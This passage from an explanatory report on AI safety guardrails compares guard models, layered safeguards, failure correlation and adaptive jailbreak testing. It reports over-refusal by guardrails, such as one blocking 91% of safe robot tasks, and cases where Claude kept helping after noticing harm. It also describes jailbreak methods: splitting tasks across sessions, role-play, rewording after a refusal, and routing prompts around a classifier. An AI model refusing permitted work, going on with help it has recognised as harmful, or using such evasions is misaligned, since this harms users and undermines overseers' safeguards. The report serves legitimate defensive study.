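*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, October 2026) extends this idea with a guard called LR-Guard. LR-Guard learned from a model that writes the best case for an innocent reading of a request and the best case for a harmful one, then compares them. It replaces this text with 32 learned tokens that it processes in one pass instead of one after another. Handling one request at a time, LR-Guard took 505 milliseconds, while the model it learned from took 9.8 seconds, or 19.4 times as long. The verdict alone took 70 milliseconds, and most of the total went on writing out the final label and the phrases that made a prompt unsafe.

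Much of the speedup reflects how slow the teacher model is, so it doesn't show that LR-Guard is faster than REALGUARD. One version of LR-Guard wrongly flagged 4% of harmless prompts in a test built around alarming words, but 40% in another dataset. That version was trained on a different dataset's labels, so some of these errors may reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful. Developers would need to test LR-Guard on their own rules and traffic before letting it refuse users.

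### When blocking ruins the product

Wrong refusals can be far worse for users than delay. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, showed this with language models that control a robot in simulated homes. They tested six guardrails on 300 safe household tasks and 300 dangerous ones, such as starting a fire. They disguised the dangerous tasks with five kinds of jailbreak. The table shows some results with GPT-4o, an old model, as the planner.

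| Guardrail | Dangerous tasks carried out | Safe tasks blocked | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 0% | 64.8% |
| AgentSpec, fixed rules for each action | 35.6% | 3.4% | 63.8% |
| Llama Guard, reading the plan and a camera image | 34.1% | 11.7% | 57.9% |
| Llama Guard, reading only the plan | 21.2% | 21.7% | 53.0% |
| EMBGuard, reading only the plan | 19.6% | 31.1% | 45.8% |
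| RoboSafe, a language model judging each action | 5.8% | 91.0% | 11.3% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that guarded robots complete fewer safe tasks mainly because the guardrails wrongly block some of them. A simple calculation supports this. If a guardrail blocked safe tasks at random and did no other harm, the robot would complete 64.8% of the remaining tasks. This predicts completion rates of 57%, 51% and 45% for the three guardrails that read the plan, all within about two percentage points of the actual rates. RoboSafe did somewhat better than predicted, perhaps because it can correct a plan instead of abandoning it.

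The trade-off depends on what Llama Guard reads. When it read only the user's request, it blocked 2.7% of safe tasks and the robot carried out 20.1% of dangerous ones. Both rates were lower than when it read the plan.

RoboSafe was also the slowest guardrail, taking 22.8 seconds per safe task for its own checks. AgentSpec's fixed rules took almost no time, and Llama Guard and EMBGuard took less than a second. But measuring only total task time can make a guardrail look better than it is. With one version of EMBGuard, tasks took 4% less time on average than with no guardrail, because the ones it wrongly blocked ended early.

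### What training costs

A model that has learned to refuse immediately needs no extra computation per request, but the developer pays beforehand for training examples, computing time and tests. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that retraining and testing a model costs $500,000 and a runtime check costs $0.0001 per request. Training becomes cheaper after 5 billion requests. A service with 100 million requests a day would get there in 50 days, but one with a million a day would need almost 14 years, long after it had replaced the model. Even then, training saves money only if the developer can safely drop the runtime check.

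Retraining can also make a model worse at something else, so the developer has to repeat the tests that earlier versions passed (regression tests). Small changes in the false refusal rate are hard to detect. If it doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, a test with 1,000 harmless requests would show two refusals on average instead of one, which could easily be chance. A reliable comparison would need tens of thousands of requests, ideally in several languages and subjects. General ability needs testing too, since poor training examples can badly damage it. Training a separate guard avoids that damage because it doesn't change the answering model, though a badly trained guard may block good answers.

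A guard is also usually quicker to change. An engineer can adjust a threshold in minutes, although testing it takes longer. Retraining REALGUARD took 6 to 30 hours on four processors, not counting data preparation. Uber's guard often needs no retraining, because it reads a written list of what each agent is allowed to do. Pal and colleagues describe how a new list goes through tests and human review, then runs in the background on live traffic before it can block anyone. If the new list causes trouble, engineers restore the old one.

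In their benchmark, one revision of these lists raised the share of off-topic messages caught from 83.3% to 93.5%, while wrongful blocks stayed below 4%. Adding a list of forbidden requests more than doubled wrongful blocks, to 8.2%, and slightly lowered overall accuracy. A quick change can therefore do immediate harm, which is a good reason for the background trial.

Retraining the answering model takes the longest, at least for a leading model with a large set of regression tests. Adding instructions to the system prompt is faster, and it greatly reduced Claude Fable 5.1's harmful replies. However, the model has to process those instructions with every request, and they can change its behaviour in unrelated conversations.

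### How a wrong refusal feels

Two safeguards with the same false-refusal rate can annoy users to very different degrees. If an input check blocks the question about killing a frozen process, the user gets a fixed message and loses a few seconds. If the message doesn't identify the problem, the user has to guess which word to change. Attackers also reword blocked requests, so an honest user who tries several versions may look suspicious.

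A block during streaming is more jarring. The novelist may be halfway through the poisoning scene when the text stops, perhaps because one sentence of dialogue looked like a recipe for poison. Showing only checked text reduces the risk of showing something harmful, but it doesn't make the interruption less frustrating. If the system only pauses while a slower check runs, the novelist may still get the rest of the scene.

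The answering model can handle a mistake more gracefully, by giving a partial answer or asking the network tester what the test is for. Users can also argue with it, which helps honest people but gives liars another chance. If the model leaves something out of a partial answer without saying so, however, the tester may think the advice is complete, whereas anyone who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere.

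The timing of a refusal matters even more with an agent. If a backup stops after the files are compressed but before they are transferred, the administrator has to clean up the unfinished job. In the robot tests, when Llama Guard read only the request, it stopped the attacks it caught within 2% to 6% of the time an unguarded run would take. AgentSpec, which checks each action, needed between 51% and 115%. Later checks have more evidence to use, but their false alarms leave more work half finished.

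Average rates also don't show who gets refused. Five hundred wrongful blocks in a million requests could fall on 500 people who each try again and forget about it, or on 50 toxicologists who each sent 20 requests and had half of them blocked. The service would be nearly useless to the toxicologists, and exempting their laboratory would help them far more than slightly lowering the average.

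## Whether two safeguards miss the same requests

A developer that uses both a runtime check and safety training hopes that one will catch what the other misses. Suppose the answering model complies with 10% of disguised requests and a guard model also misses 10%. Together they could let through between 0% and 10% of the requests, depending on how much their misses overlap, a property researchers call failure correlation.

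### The joint-failure formula

Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of harmful requests that two safeguards miss when both judge the same requests. The share that both miss is

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two safeguards' results, counting each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. If the misses are independent, ρ is 0 and only p₁p₂ remains, so two safeguards that each miss 10% of requests would both miss the same 1%. The share that both miss is higher than p₁p₂ when ρ is positive and lower when it is negative.

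The correlation matters more as safeguards improve. The table is based on an assumed correlation of 0.43, which the next experiment shows is realistic for two language models judging the same material.

| Each safeguard misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, with a correlation of 0.43 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 4.9% | 5 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.44% | 44 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.043% | about 430 |

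In the last row, the second safeguard still stops 57% of the requests that the first misses, so it is well worth having. But a developer who multiplied the two miss rates would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 400. The correlation might not stay the same as miss rates fall, so the lower rows are only an illustration.

A low correlation can also be misleading when one safeguard is much weaker than the other. If one misses 50% of requests and the other 10%, at most 10% of requests can get past both, so the formula limits ρ to 0.33. At that value, the weaker safeguard misses everything the stronger one misses, so it adds no protection.

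### Two judges, or a judge and a set of rules

The value of 0.43 comes from an October 2026 experiment in Yang's *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) on gates that check an agent's actions before they take effect. Yang used 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of them dangerous enough to block. Four gates each used a language model as the judge, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. A fifth gate used no language model and searched the text of each action for 174 fixed patterns.

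Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. (An older version of Opus had answered almost half of the batches sent to Opus 5.) If their misses were independent, they should both have missed 1.1%, or about six actions. They both missed 29, which is 5.2%. Solving the formula for the correlation gives

ρ = (0.0518 − 0.0111) / 0.0943 ≈ 0.43

The rules were slightly less accurate than either judge and missed 13.4%. But the rules and the Opus judge missed only seven of the same actions, or 1.3%, compared with the eight expected if their misses were independent. Yang found no detectable correlation between the rules and any of the judges, although there were too few shared misses to establish that they were independent.

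To express such results as a single number, Yang calculates how many independent layers would do as well as the real ones:

n = ln P(all miss) / ln g

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is √(p₁p₂). If n independent layers each missed a share g of requests, a share gⁿ would get past all of them. For the two Claude judges, ln 0.0518 / ln 0.1054 is 1.32, so a developer running both gets the protection of about one and a third independent judges. For the rules and the Opus judge, the figure is 2.06. Two layers with equal miss rates that overlap completely would score 1, but the minimum is higher if their miss rates differ, so Yang reports the minimum beside each result.

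The gates could also refer an action to a person for review, and Yang ran the analysis twice, counting referrals first as catches and then as misses. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the dangerous actions, so its miss rate was 1.4% under the first count and 9.8% under the second. Under the second count, any two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and the rules combined with any one judge to 1.9 to 2.1.

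Using a second judge from a different company made little difference. Yang added a DeepSeek model for part of the test, and by the strict count, pairing it with any of the other judges gave about 1.3 layers, much like pairing two Claude models.

### What another layer adds

Developers usually choose a guard by its accuracy when tested alone. Yang compared that accuracy with what a gate adds to a system that already has three judges. To measure this, Yang counted the dangerous actions that the gate caught after all three judges let them through. The totals below use the strict count and cover all four possible trios of judges, so the same action can count more than once.

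| Gate added to three judges | Miss rate alone | Newly caught actions |
|---|---|---|
| A fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| The rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| The rules with an added pack for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 |
| A separate list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

A fourth judge and the rules were about equally accurate alone, but the rules caught almost four times as many of the actions that the other judges had missed. The pack for cloud services made the rules more accurate but didn't improve the system as a whole, because the judges already caught nearly all the extra actions the pack recognised. The short list of patterns looks useless when tested alone, but it caught a few actions that three language models had missed.

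These results may overstate the protection that other developers would get from adding a list of patterns, because the rules' developers had tuned or patched them using the collections that supplied 473 of the 560 dangerous actions. The rules missed 52.9% of the remaining 87, which involved subjects they weren't written for. Even a fully independent gate with that miss rate would let through about half of what its partner misses. Yang also tested the gates on 558 risky scripts from another research team. Every gate missed most of them, and the overlap between the rules' misses and the judges' misses was about halfway between the level expected from independence and the maximum possible.

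Fixed patterns also suit an agent's commands better than conversation. A rule that blocks transfers to unapproved servers would stop the data thief, but no list of patterns could reliably pick out the poisoning scenes that contain a working method. That takes something that understands language, as the answering model does. A guard model and a model's trained judgment are therefore probably more like Yang's two judges than like a judge and a set of rules. This is an inference, because Yang tested only gates.

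### A stack of seven safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) explain in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* why attacking each safeguard separately and comparing which attacks succeed can give a misleading measure of failure correlation. An attacker who adjusts each prompt to the safeguard it faces sends different prompts to different safeguards, while the joint-failure formula requires both to judge the same prompt. They therefore asked separately whether attackers could get the same harmful behaviours past each safeguard, whether two safeguards missed the same inputs, and how often attacks succeeded against the whole pipeline.

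The main tests used seven safeguards to protect Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. Two checked for unusual text, two were activation probes, and one was a guard model with 8 billion parameters. The other two changed how the model answered. One added a system prompt encouraging refusals, and the other had the model answer several slightly scrambled copies of a prompt, then returned an answer of the kind that most copies received. An automated search then tried to get 100 harmful behaviours from the model despite each safeguard.

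With the guard model excluded, the correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. The researchers also ran the same attack three times on Vicuna with no safeguards, and the results of those runs had an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards exceeded this baseline by more than 0.03, which is less than the variation among the repeated runs. The high correlations therefore reflect an attack that keeps succeeding on the same behaviours, and this experiment gives no grounds for attributing them to anything the safeguards have in common.

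Much of the agreement between safeguards arose because some harmful replies are easier to get from Vicuna than others, whichever safeguard is used. After the researchers accounted for how often requests for each behaviour succeeded without safeguards, the average correlation between pairs of safeguards fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

In this comparison, every safeguard received the same 800 attack prompts. One text filter and one probe had a correlation of 1, but only because neither blocked any prompts. Two more safeguards blocked very few, while the guard model blocked 786. A correlation between safeguards that block almost nothing is weak evidence about their designs, so Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always including the unprotected model in the comparison.

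With all seven safeguards, about 2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 3% for the guard model alone. These rates are too low to show whether the other six helped. Without the guard model, 57% of attacks succeeded against the remaining six, more than the 47% predicted from the separate tests. The best of the six let through 65% on its own, so adding the other five lowered the rate by only about 7 percentage points. The researchers also combined safeguards into four pairs, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

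Innocent users are better off when safeguards wrongly refuse the same requests. Two safeguards that each refuse 5% of harmless requests will together refuse 9.75% if their errors are independent, but only 5% if they refuse the same ones. The seven safeguards' refusals did overlap. The researchers tested each safeguard separately on 100 harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones, and at least one safeguard led to a refusal on 60 of them, compared with 81 if the refusals had been independent.

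The assembled stack refused 83 prompts, including 23 that no safeguard had caused the model to refuse when tested alone. The refusal-encouraging prompt and the scrambling method both change how the model answers, and together they caused refusals that neither caused separately. On another set of 400 harmless but alarming prompts, the stack refused 398, while Vicuna alone refused 16%. A developer can't calculate the false-refusal rate of such a system from tests of its parts, even if those tests record which requests each part refuses.

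Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7B, which is about as old but refuses more readily. Without safeguards, the attack succeeded on only about 15% of behaviours, and the correlation between repeated runs varied from 0.17 to 0.50, too widely to provide a useful baseline. The six-safeguard stack again let through more attacks than predicted, 6.3% rather than the predicted 1.3%, which was slightly more than its best safeguard let through alone.

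Both models are far weaker than current ones, so these rates have little bearing on a system like the one around Astra. The difficulty with Llama-2 is more relevant, because it would be greater with a current model. A correlation is easiest to measure when both safeguards fail often, and developers try not to release systems whose safeguards do.

The results also depended on the attack. The guard model let through 3% of the original attacks but 19% of those from a second method, even though the second method made only a thirtieth as many attempts. That method used a language model to rewrite each request. A correlation measured on one kind of disguise may therefore be wrong for another.

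### A guard and the model's own refusals

None of the experiments above measures how often a runtime layer and the answering model's trained judgment miss the same requests. Three others, all with small models, provide some evidence.

In a survey of guardrails in *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) suggested that a guard which reads replies may overlap with the model's own refusals. They tested GuardReasoner with Llama-3-8B against nine kinds of attack. By the survey's measure, the guard let through 14.1% of attacks when it read the reply and 28.0% when it read the request. Yet the overall attack success rate was slightly lower with the request reader, at 13.5% compared with 14.1%. According to the researchers, the model had often already refused by the time the reply reader made its decision, so the guard added less protection.

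That is plausible, but their numbers are weak evidence for it. For the versions of GuardReasoner, Llama Guard and WildGuard that read replies, the share of attacks that passed the guard is identical to the overall attack success rate. The pass rate for these guards apparently counts only harmful replies that got through, while the rate for a guard that reads requests counts every harmful request that got through, including those Llama-3 then refused. The two rates therefore aren't comparable.

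The survey's results for the request reader allow a rough calculation of overlap. In six of the nine attacks, the prompts didn't change in response to the guard. Across these six, an average of 10.0% of attempts succeeded against Llama-3 alone, and the guard missed 24.5%. If the two failed independently, multiplying these averages would predict that both fail on 2.4% of attempts, but the actual rate was 4.2%. Multiplying the rates for each kind of attack before averaging predicts 3.7%, so about two-thirds of the gap between 2.4% and 4.2% comes from combining easy and hard kinds of attack. One kind, which built up over several questions, succeeded against Llama-3 alone 22.7% of the time and got past the guard 74% of the time, while another rarely succeeded against either.

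Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, examined how many of a guarded system's refusals come from the guard and how many from the model. They placed a guard model, WildGuard, in front of two small open models and disguised 100 harmful requests as program code or formal logic. Requests blocked by the guard never reach the model, so the researchers could count the guard's blocks and the model's refusals separately. The guard accounted for only 41% to 45% of the refusals.

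They also measured how often each model gave a harmful reply without the guard, so readers can compare the combined results with those expected if the two safeguards missed requests independently.

| Model and disguise | Guard misses | Model alone gives harmful reply | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B, code | 72% | 57% | 41% | 48% |
| InternVL3-8B, formal logic | 70% | 39% | 27% | 25% |
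| Pixtral-12B, code | 72% | 60% | 43% | 44% |
| Pixtral-12B, formal logic | 70% | 51% | 36% | 31% |

The predicted and observed rates both average 37% across the four rows, so there is no overall sign of overlap. The observed rate is above the prediction in some rows and below it in others, with correlations from about −0.2 to 0.3, but each row has only 100 requests, so some of that variation is probably chance. The guard missed at least 70% of the attacks in every row, so these results are also a poor guide to stronger guards.

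An earlier experiment in this comparison supports the same conclusion. The filter tested by Cognetti and Krishnamachari let through 22 of 720 harmful prompts, and the small model behind it answered 17 of them. At its usual rate it would have answered about 16, so the model was about as likely to answer the prompts the filter missed as other harmful prompts. But the model refused only about a quarter of the harmful prompts overall, so it had little trained judgment to compare.

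A combined refusal rate can even hide a guard that does nothing. Zhang and colleagues put harmful requests into images and tested InternVL3-8B with two guards. With a guard that could read images, the system refused all 100 requests, and the guard produced 99 of those refusals. With a guard that could read only text, the system refused 91, but InternVL3 produced all of those refusals itself.

Pixtral-12B answered such requests much more often. Attacks on it succeeded 60% of the time without a guard and about as often with a text-only guard, but only 2% of the time with the guard that could read images. A developer who replaced InternVL3 with Pixtral and kept the text-only guard could lose most of the system's protection.

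### Why misses overlap

The simplest reason two safeguards miss the same requests is that some requests are hard for any safeguard to judge. A network thief's message, for example, can be identical to an honest tester's. If the guard and the answering model both allow it, replacing the guard with one from another company won't help.

How much of the overlap comes from difficult cases is hard to estimate. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses to difficulty, depending on which other gates help define a difficult case and how referrals count. The rest does not necessarily come from a flaw the judges share, because the difficulty scores are imprecise.

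Similar models may also make similar mistakes. Anthropic uses Claude Haiku 4.5 as a second-stage classifier to protect other Claude models, and its self-assessment method uses the answering model itself. If Claude misses a disguised request while answering, it might well miss it again when reviewing the conversation.

A check by the same model can still be useful when the model can recognise a request as harmful but answers it anyway. The models that Yong and Bach studied answered most openly harmful requests, even though they could nearly always classify them correctly. A separate copy that only classified requests could have stopped most of those failures. It would help less with a disguise that prevents the model from recognising the harm.

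Using different model families doesn't guarantee different mistakes either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models had an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine were wrong on 51 test items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors. These experiments didn't test the detection of disguised requests, but they make it less surprising that Yang's DeepSeek judge added so little.

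Shared training data is another likely cause. If a developer uses one written policy to train both the answering model and a guard, a harmful subject that the policy omits could be missing from the training of both. Guards can also learn patterns from example replies written by other models. According to *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026), developers often use safety-trained models to write these examples. Refusal phrases then appear almost only in replies labelled harmless, so guards learn to treat such a phrase as a sign of safety.

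This could cause both safeguards to miss the same request when a model refuses in its opening sentence and then gives much of the help anyway. Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes did something similar with questions about illegal drugs. A guard that has learned this shortcut might let the reply through because of its opening and miss the harmful part.

### Choosing safeguards that fail differently

Dung and Mai (2026) make a more general argument about shared failures in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Companies often defend using many imperfect safety techniques by saying that an accident requires all of them to fail. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, that happens 10% of the time, the same rate as with one technique alone.

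One analysis compared seven techniques for training or designing safe AI systems against seven general conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capabilities or a model that pretends to share its developers' goals. Training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI system, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model all fit easily into current training, and they are vulnerable to almost all the same conditions. In that analysis, the last two share all six of their weaknesses, so a company that used both would have less protection than the number of techniques suggests.

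Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique that fails under different conditions to a more reliable one that duplicates existing protection. Yang's rules, for example, added more than another judge of similar accuracy. For disguised requests, the same reasoning supports a runtime layer that uses different evidence from the answering model, such as a record of earlier requests or an account's payment details. Activation probes are harder to place because they depend on what the answering model has learned, yet Anthropic found that its probe's rankings correlated less with a classifier's than two classifiers' rankings did with each other.

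The argument is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call their ratings highly uncertain. They address catastrophes caused by advanced AI systems, not users who disguise requests. They did not include monitoring in the comparison, but consider it a promising addition because it differs so much from the techniques they examined.

### The missing measurement

No published experiment appears to have measured whether a current model's trained judgment and an external layer tend to miss the same requests. Combined attack success rates can't show this, because two moderately good safeguards with independent misses can produce the same combined rate as one very good safeguard and one that adds nothing.

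A direct test would send the same disguised requests to the model with its external filters off and to the filter alone, then count how many both missed. The filter would have to receive exactly what an attacker sends. When Zhang and colleagues gave WildGuard the plain request hidden inside each disguise, it blocked 98 of 100, compared with 28 to 30 of the disguised versions. The test should also report each kind of disguise separately, since mixing easy and hard ones can by itself make the two safeguards' misses correlate.

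The test would need a large but feasible number of requests. If the model and the filter each missed 1% of 10,000 requests, both would be expected to miss the same request once if their misses were independent, and about 44 times if their misses had a correlation of 0.43. Anthropic already tests Claude on harmful requests with the outside safeguards removed, so it could run its classifiers on the same requests and publish the number that both missed.

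## Attackers who adapt to the safeguard

A determined attacker whose first disguise fails will change it and try again. Researchers call an attack adjusted to a particular safeguard an adaptive attack. Sending the same requests to two safeguards can show whether they miss the same ones, but not how well either would withstand adaptive attacks.

Developers can train a safeguard against published jailbreaks, so a high score on a fixed list of attacks may mean only that the safeguard has learned the list. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested the two models with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful goals, and had three other models vote on every apparent success. Fixed methods of obscuring a request almost never worked, so a test using only those methods would have found almost nothing wrong with either model. Most of the successes came from attacks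 that kept revising the request, and the strongest of these got past Opus 4.8 on more than a tenth of the goals.

Published defences have a poor record against attackers who adapt. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) reports that attackers publicly broke some of the strongest within hours of release. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

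### What a fair test needs

In a fair test, the attackers should know how the defence works, as the six people who attacked Brown and colleagues' monitor did. Real attackers may not know at first, but they can read published methods and learn by trial and error. A safeguard that depends on secrecy could fail suddenly once somebody works out how it operates.

Testers also need to know what the safeguard is supposed to stop. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed claims of a Claude Fable 5 jailbreak soon after the model's release. Anthropic later published a detailed list of the cybersecurity harms that Fable 5's classifiers are and aren't designed to prevent, along with a draft scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. Without such a list, a tester could count an answer as a failure when the developer meant to allow it.

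The test should have a stated budget, because a success rate means little without the amount of effort behind it. If each attempt costs c and succeeds independently with probability p, the average cost of one success is

average cost = c / p

If a safeguard stops 99.9% of attempts and each attempt costs 10 cents, a success costs the attacker only $100 on average. An attacker who learns from each failure would probably pay less.

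In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety research organisation FAR.AI tested how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted under the same conditions. That is a large difference in security, but other testers had found jailbreaks for both of the more resistant models earlier in the year.

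Attackers should also see the same responses as a real user and be free to act on them. Finally, somebody has to check whether the answers are useful to the attackers. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), graders look for subtle factual errors and penalise unreadable text. They give partial credit for real help with part of the task, but none for harmless general information. An opening warning doesn't count in the model's favour unless it changes the content. By this standard, a model that writes the poisoning scene with useless chemistry has resisted the attack, although a program that only searched for refusals would record the attack as successful.

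### What an attacker learns from each response

A program can recognise a fixed refusal, so an attacker can automatically try thousands of variations of a request and keep the ones that get through. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes an AI lab that wanted Claude's hidden reasoning to train its own model. The lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. Nearly all of them failed, but the lab used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

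A partial answer is harder to interpret. If the network thief gets a general explanation of the flaw and advice on fixing it, he can't easily tell whether the model suspected him or answers everybody that way. To automate his search, he needs a program to judge whether an answer contains what he wants, and that program will make mistakes.

Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 variations of a request, of which 10 produce a full answer and 990 a partial one. If his program for finding full answers recognises all 10 but also mistakes 5% of the partial ones for full answers, it will save about 60 answers, of which only 10 are full. If the system had refused the other 990 outright, the 10 would have stood out immediately.

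Redirecting a request can have a similar effect. When someone asks Fable 5 about a sensitive subject in cybersecurity or biology, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, according to SecurityWeek. Unless the system announces the switch, an attacker could think the attack had succeeded.

This confusion helps more when the attacker can't easily test the answer. The thief can run an exploit and see whether it works, so a partial answer won't mislead him for long, but someone seeking a method for making a poison has no such quick and safe test. Vague or redirected answers should therefore frustrate attackers more in chemistry and biology than in computer security.

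A trained model's refusal gives attackers as clear a signal as a guard model's, and the model may also explain what was wrong with the request, which helps honest users and attackers alike. Reviewing the whole account reveals the least to attackers, because a ban that arrives days later doesn't identify the message that caused it, but by then the attacker may already have the answer.

### How long experts need

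The UK AI Security Institute measures the strength of safeguards partly by how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. In December 2025, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* described a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team (the staff who simulate attacks), said in a talk that month, *State of Jailbreaks*, that the time needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to seven hours (Davies, 2025).

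That improvement varied widely by subject. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with about 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers had evidently concentrated on the subjects that worried them most. The institute also got past the safeguards of every system it tested.

The results from 2026 mostly concern computer security. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

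The institute found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of pre-release testing, some within hours. According to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card, the jailbreaks worked during long agent tasks and didn't appear to make the model less capable. They would therefore pass the usefulness test that many jailbreaks fail. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks before release, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

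OpenAI had also run its own automated searches for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. According to Forkast, they used more than 700,000 processor-hours, or about 80 years of work for a single processor. A few specialists could still find universal jailbreaks in hours, which suggests that even very large automated searches don't yet replace skilled people.

The six hours for GPT-5.5 and the seven for the best models of 2025 come from tests of different models and probably different subjects, so they don't show that progress has stopped. They also leave out the work done by machines. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how Davies's team used a program to send one system thousands of questions and prompts after it refused. A real attacker who did that might lose their account long before finding anything that worked.

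However, these figures measure how hard the first success is. If the person who finds a universal jailbreak shares it, the next person can use it in minutes without any expertise. Its value to attackers then depends mainly on how quickly the developer notices and fixes the weakness.

### Repairing a safeguard

In a November 2024 experiment, Peng and colleagues tested how quickly a guard model could learn to stop new jailbreaks. They used Llama Guard 2 to protect GPT-4o and two small open models, and gave the defence a few successful examples of six kinds of attack. For each kind, a language model then wrote 1,000 imitations with other harmful goals, and the researchers retrained the guard on these and on ordinary harmless chats.

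After the guard received only one example of each kind of attack, further attacks of the same kinds succeeded 99.6% less often than before. Modified versions that weren't among the examples succeeded 93.6% less often. Refusals of harmless chats barely rose.

Most of the improvement came from the imitations. When the researchers retrained the guard on the original examples alone, about 12% of attacks succeeded, counting familiar and modified versions together. With 1,000 imitations of each kind, about 1.3% did. Peng and colleagues also had a language model write fixed text patterns for a filter. These patterns cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold but worked much less well against modified versions.

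These results are impressive for so little evidence, but the experiment was easier than the real problem. Peng and colleagues prepared the modified attacks in advance, so nobody was probing the repaired guard for new weaknesses. They also assumed that the developer could identify successful jailbreaks afterwards. A quick repair is most useful when an attacker needs many answers to do serious harm. They acknowledge that it may not be enough if a single answer can cause a disaster.

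A 2026 repair to a commercial system took longer. On June 12, the US government restricted access to Fable 5, reportedly because Amazon had found a jailbreak that let the model search for security flaws. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic suspended the model for everyone, then announced its return on June 30 with a new system for blocking jailbreak attempts. Those 18 days included discussions with the government, so they don't show how long the technical work took.

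Developers can also learn from attackers they have already caught. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse over a year, then updated its classifiers and extended its probes to cover the behaviour of the most dangerous users.

Retraining the answering model on a new attack takes longer than blocking the attack with a classifier, because of the regression tests. It may still be worthwhile, since the model could learn to recognise a whole family of disguises and write better replies to them. The developer can do both, blocking the attack immediately with a classifier and then training the next model on examples of the attack.

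OpenAI does something like this for testing, checking Astra against jailbreaks that people found in earlier rounds to make sure old weaknesses haven't returned. Those jailbreaks are a fixed list too, so OpenAI also runs new automated attacks against the model.

### Disguises that people have used

Anthropic's September misuse report includes most of the disguises in this comparison, from role-play to split tasks. The table gives five cases.

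| Activity and disguise | What worked | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Spyware aimed at Iranians, split into ordinary web-development jobs | Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests | Safeguards were less consistent when the work came in fragments over later sessions |
| Guidance software for weapons in Yemen, with its purpose hidden and the work split across sessions | Safeguards blocked many requests, and Anthropic's investigators found the group | Some requests got through, and the group test-fired a rocket, apparently unsuccessfully |
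| An anti-torpedo system for China's navy, from a user claiming to work for a US defence supplier | Anthropic's investigators found the account | Claude helped write a technical proposal of more than 200 pages |
| Monitoring of Chinese citizens, reworded after a refusal | Claude refused the first request | Claude then wrote guidance naming ten people to control |
| Fake dating profiles, set up as ordinary role-play | Claude's reasoning occasionally identified the harm | Claude stayed in character in nearly all the conversations sampled |

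Claude's trained judgment did best when the harm was obvious in the request. When attackers split up tasks or lied about their profession, the investigators' wider view of an account was more useful. The dating case is the hardest for any check limited to single conversations, because those conversations showed neither the payments nor the deception. It is another example of a model noticing a problem and continuing anyway.

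The best evidence for the classifiers comes from biology. In May 2026, one of them blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes spread, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic investigated the blocked request and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended any harm.

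The platform's developer had also learned from the blocks, and the software sent prompts to a competitor's model when Claude was likely to refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and added a test that failed if such a prompt reached Claude. The classifier had kept Claude from helping with the most worrying requests, but the users could still get answers elsewhere.

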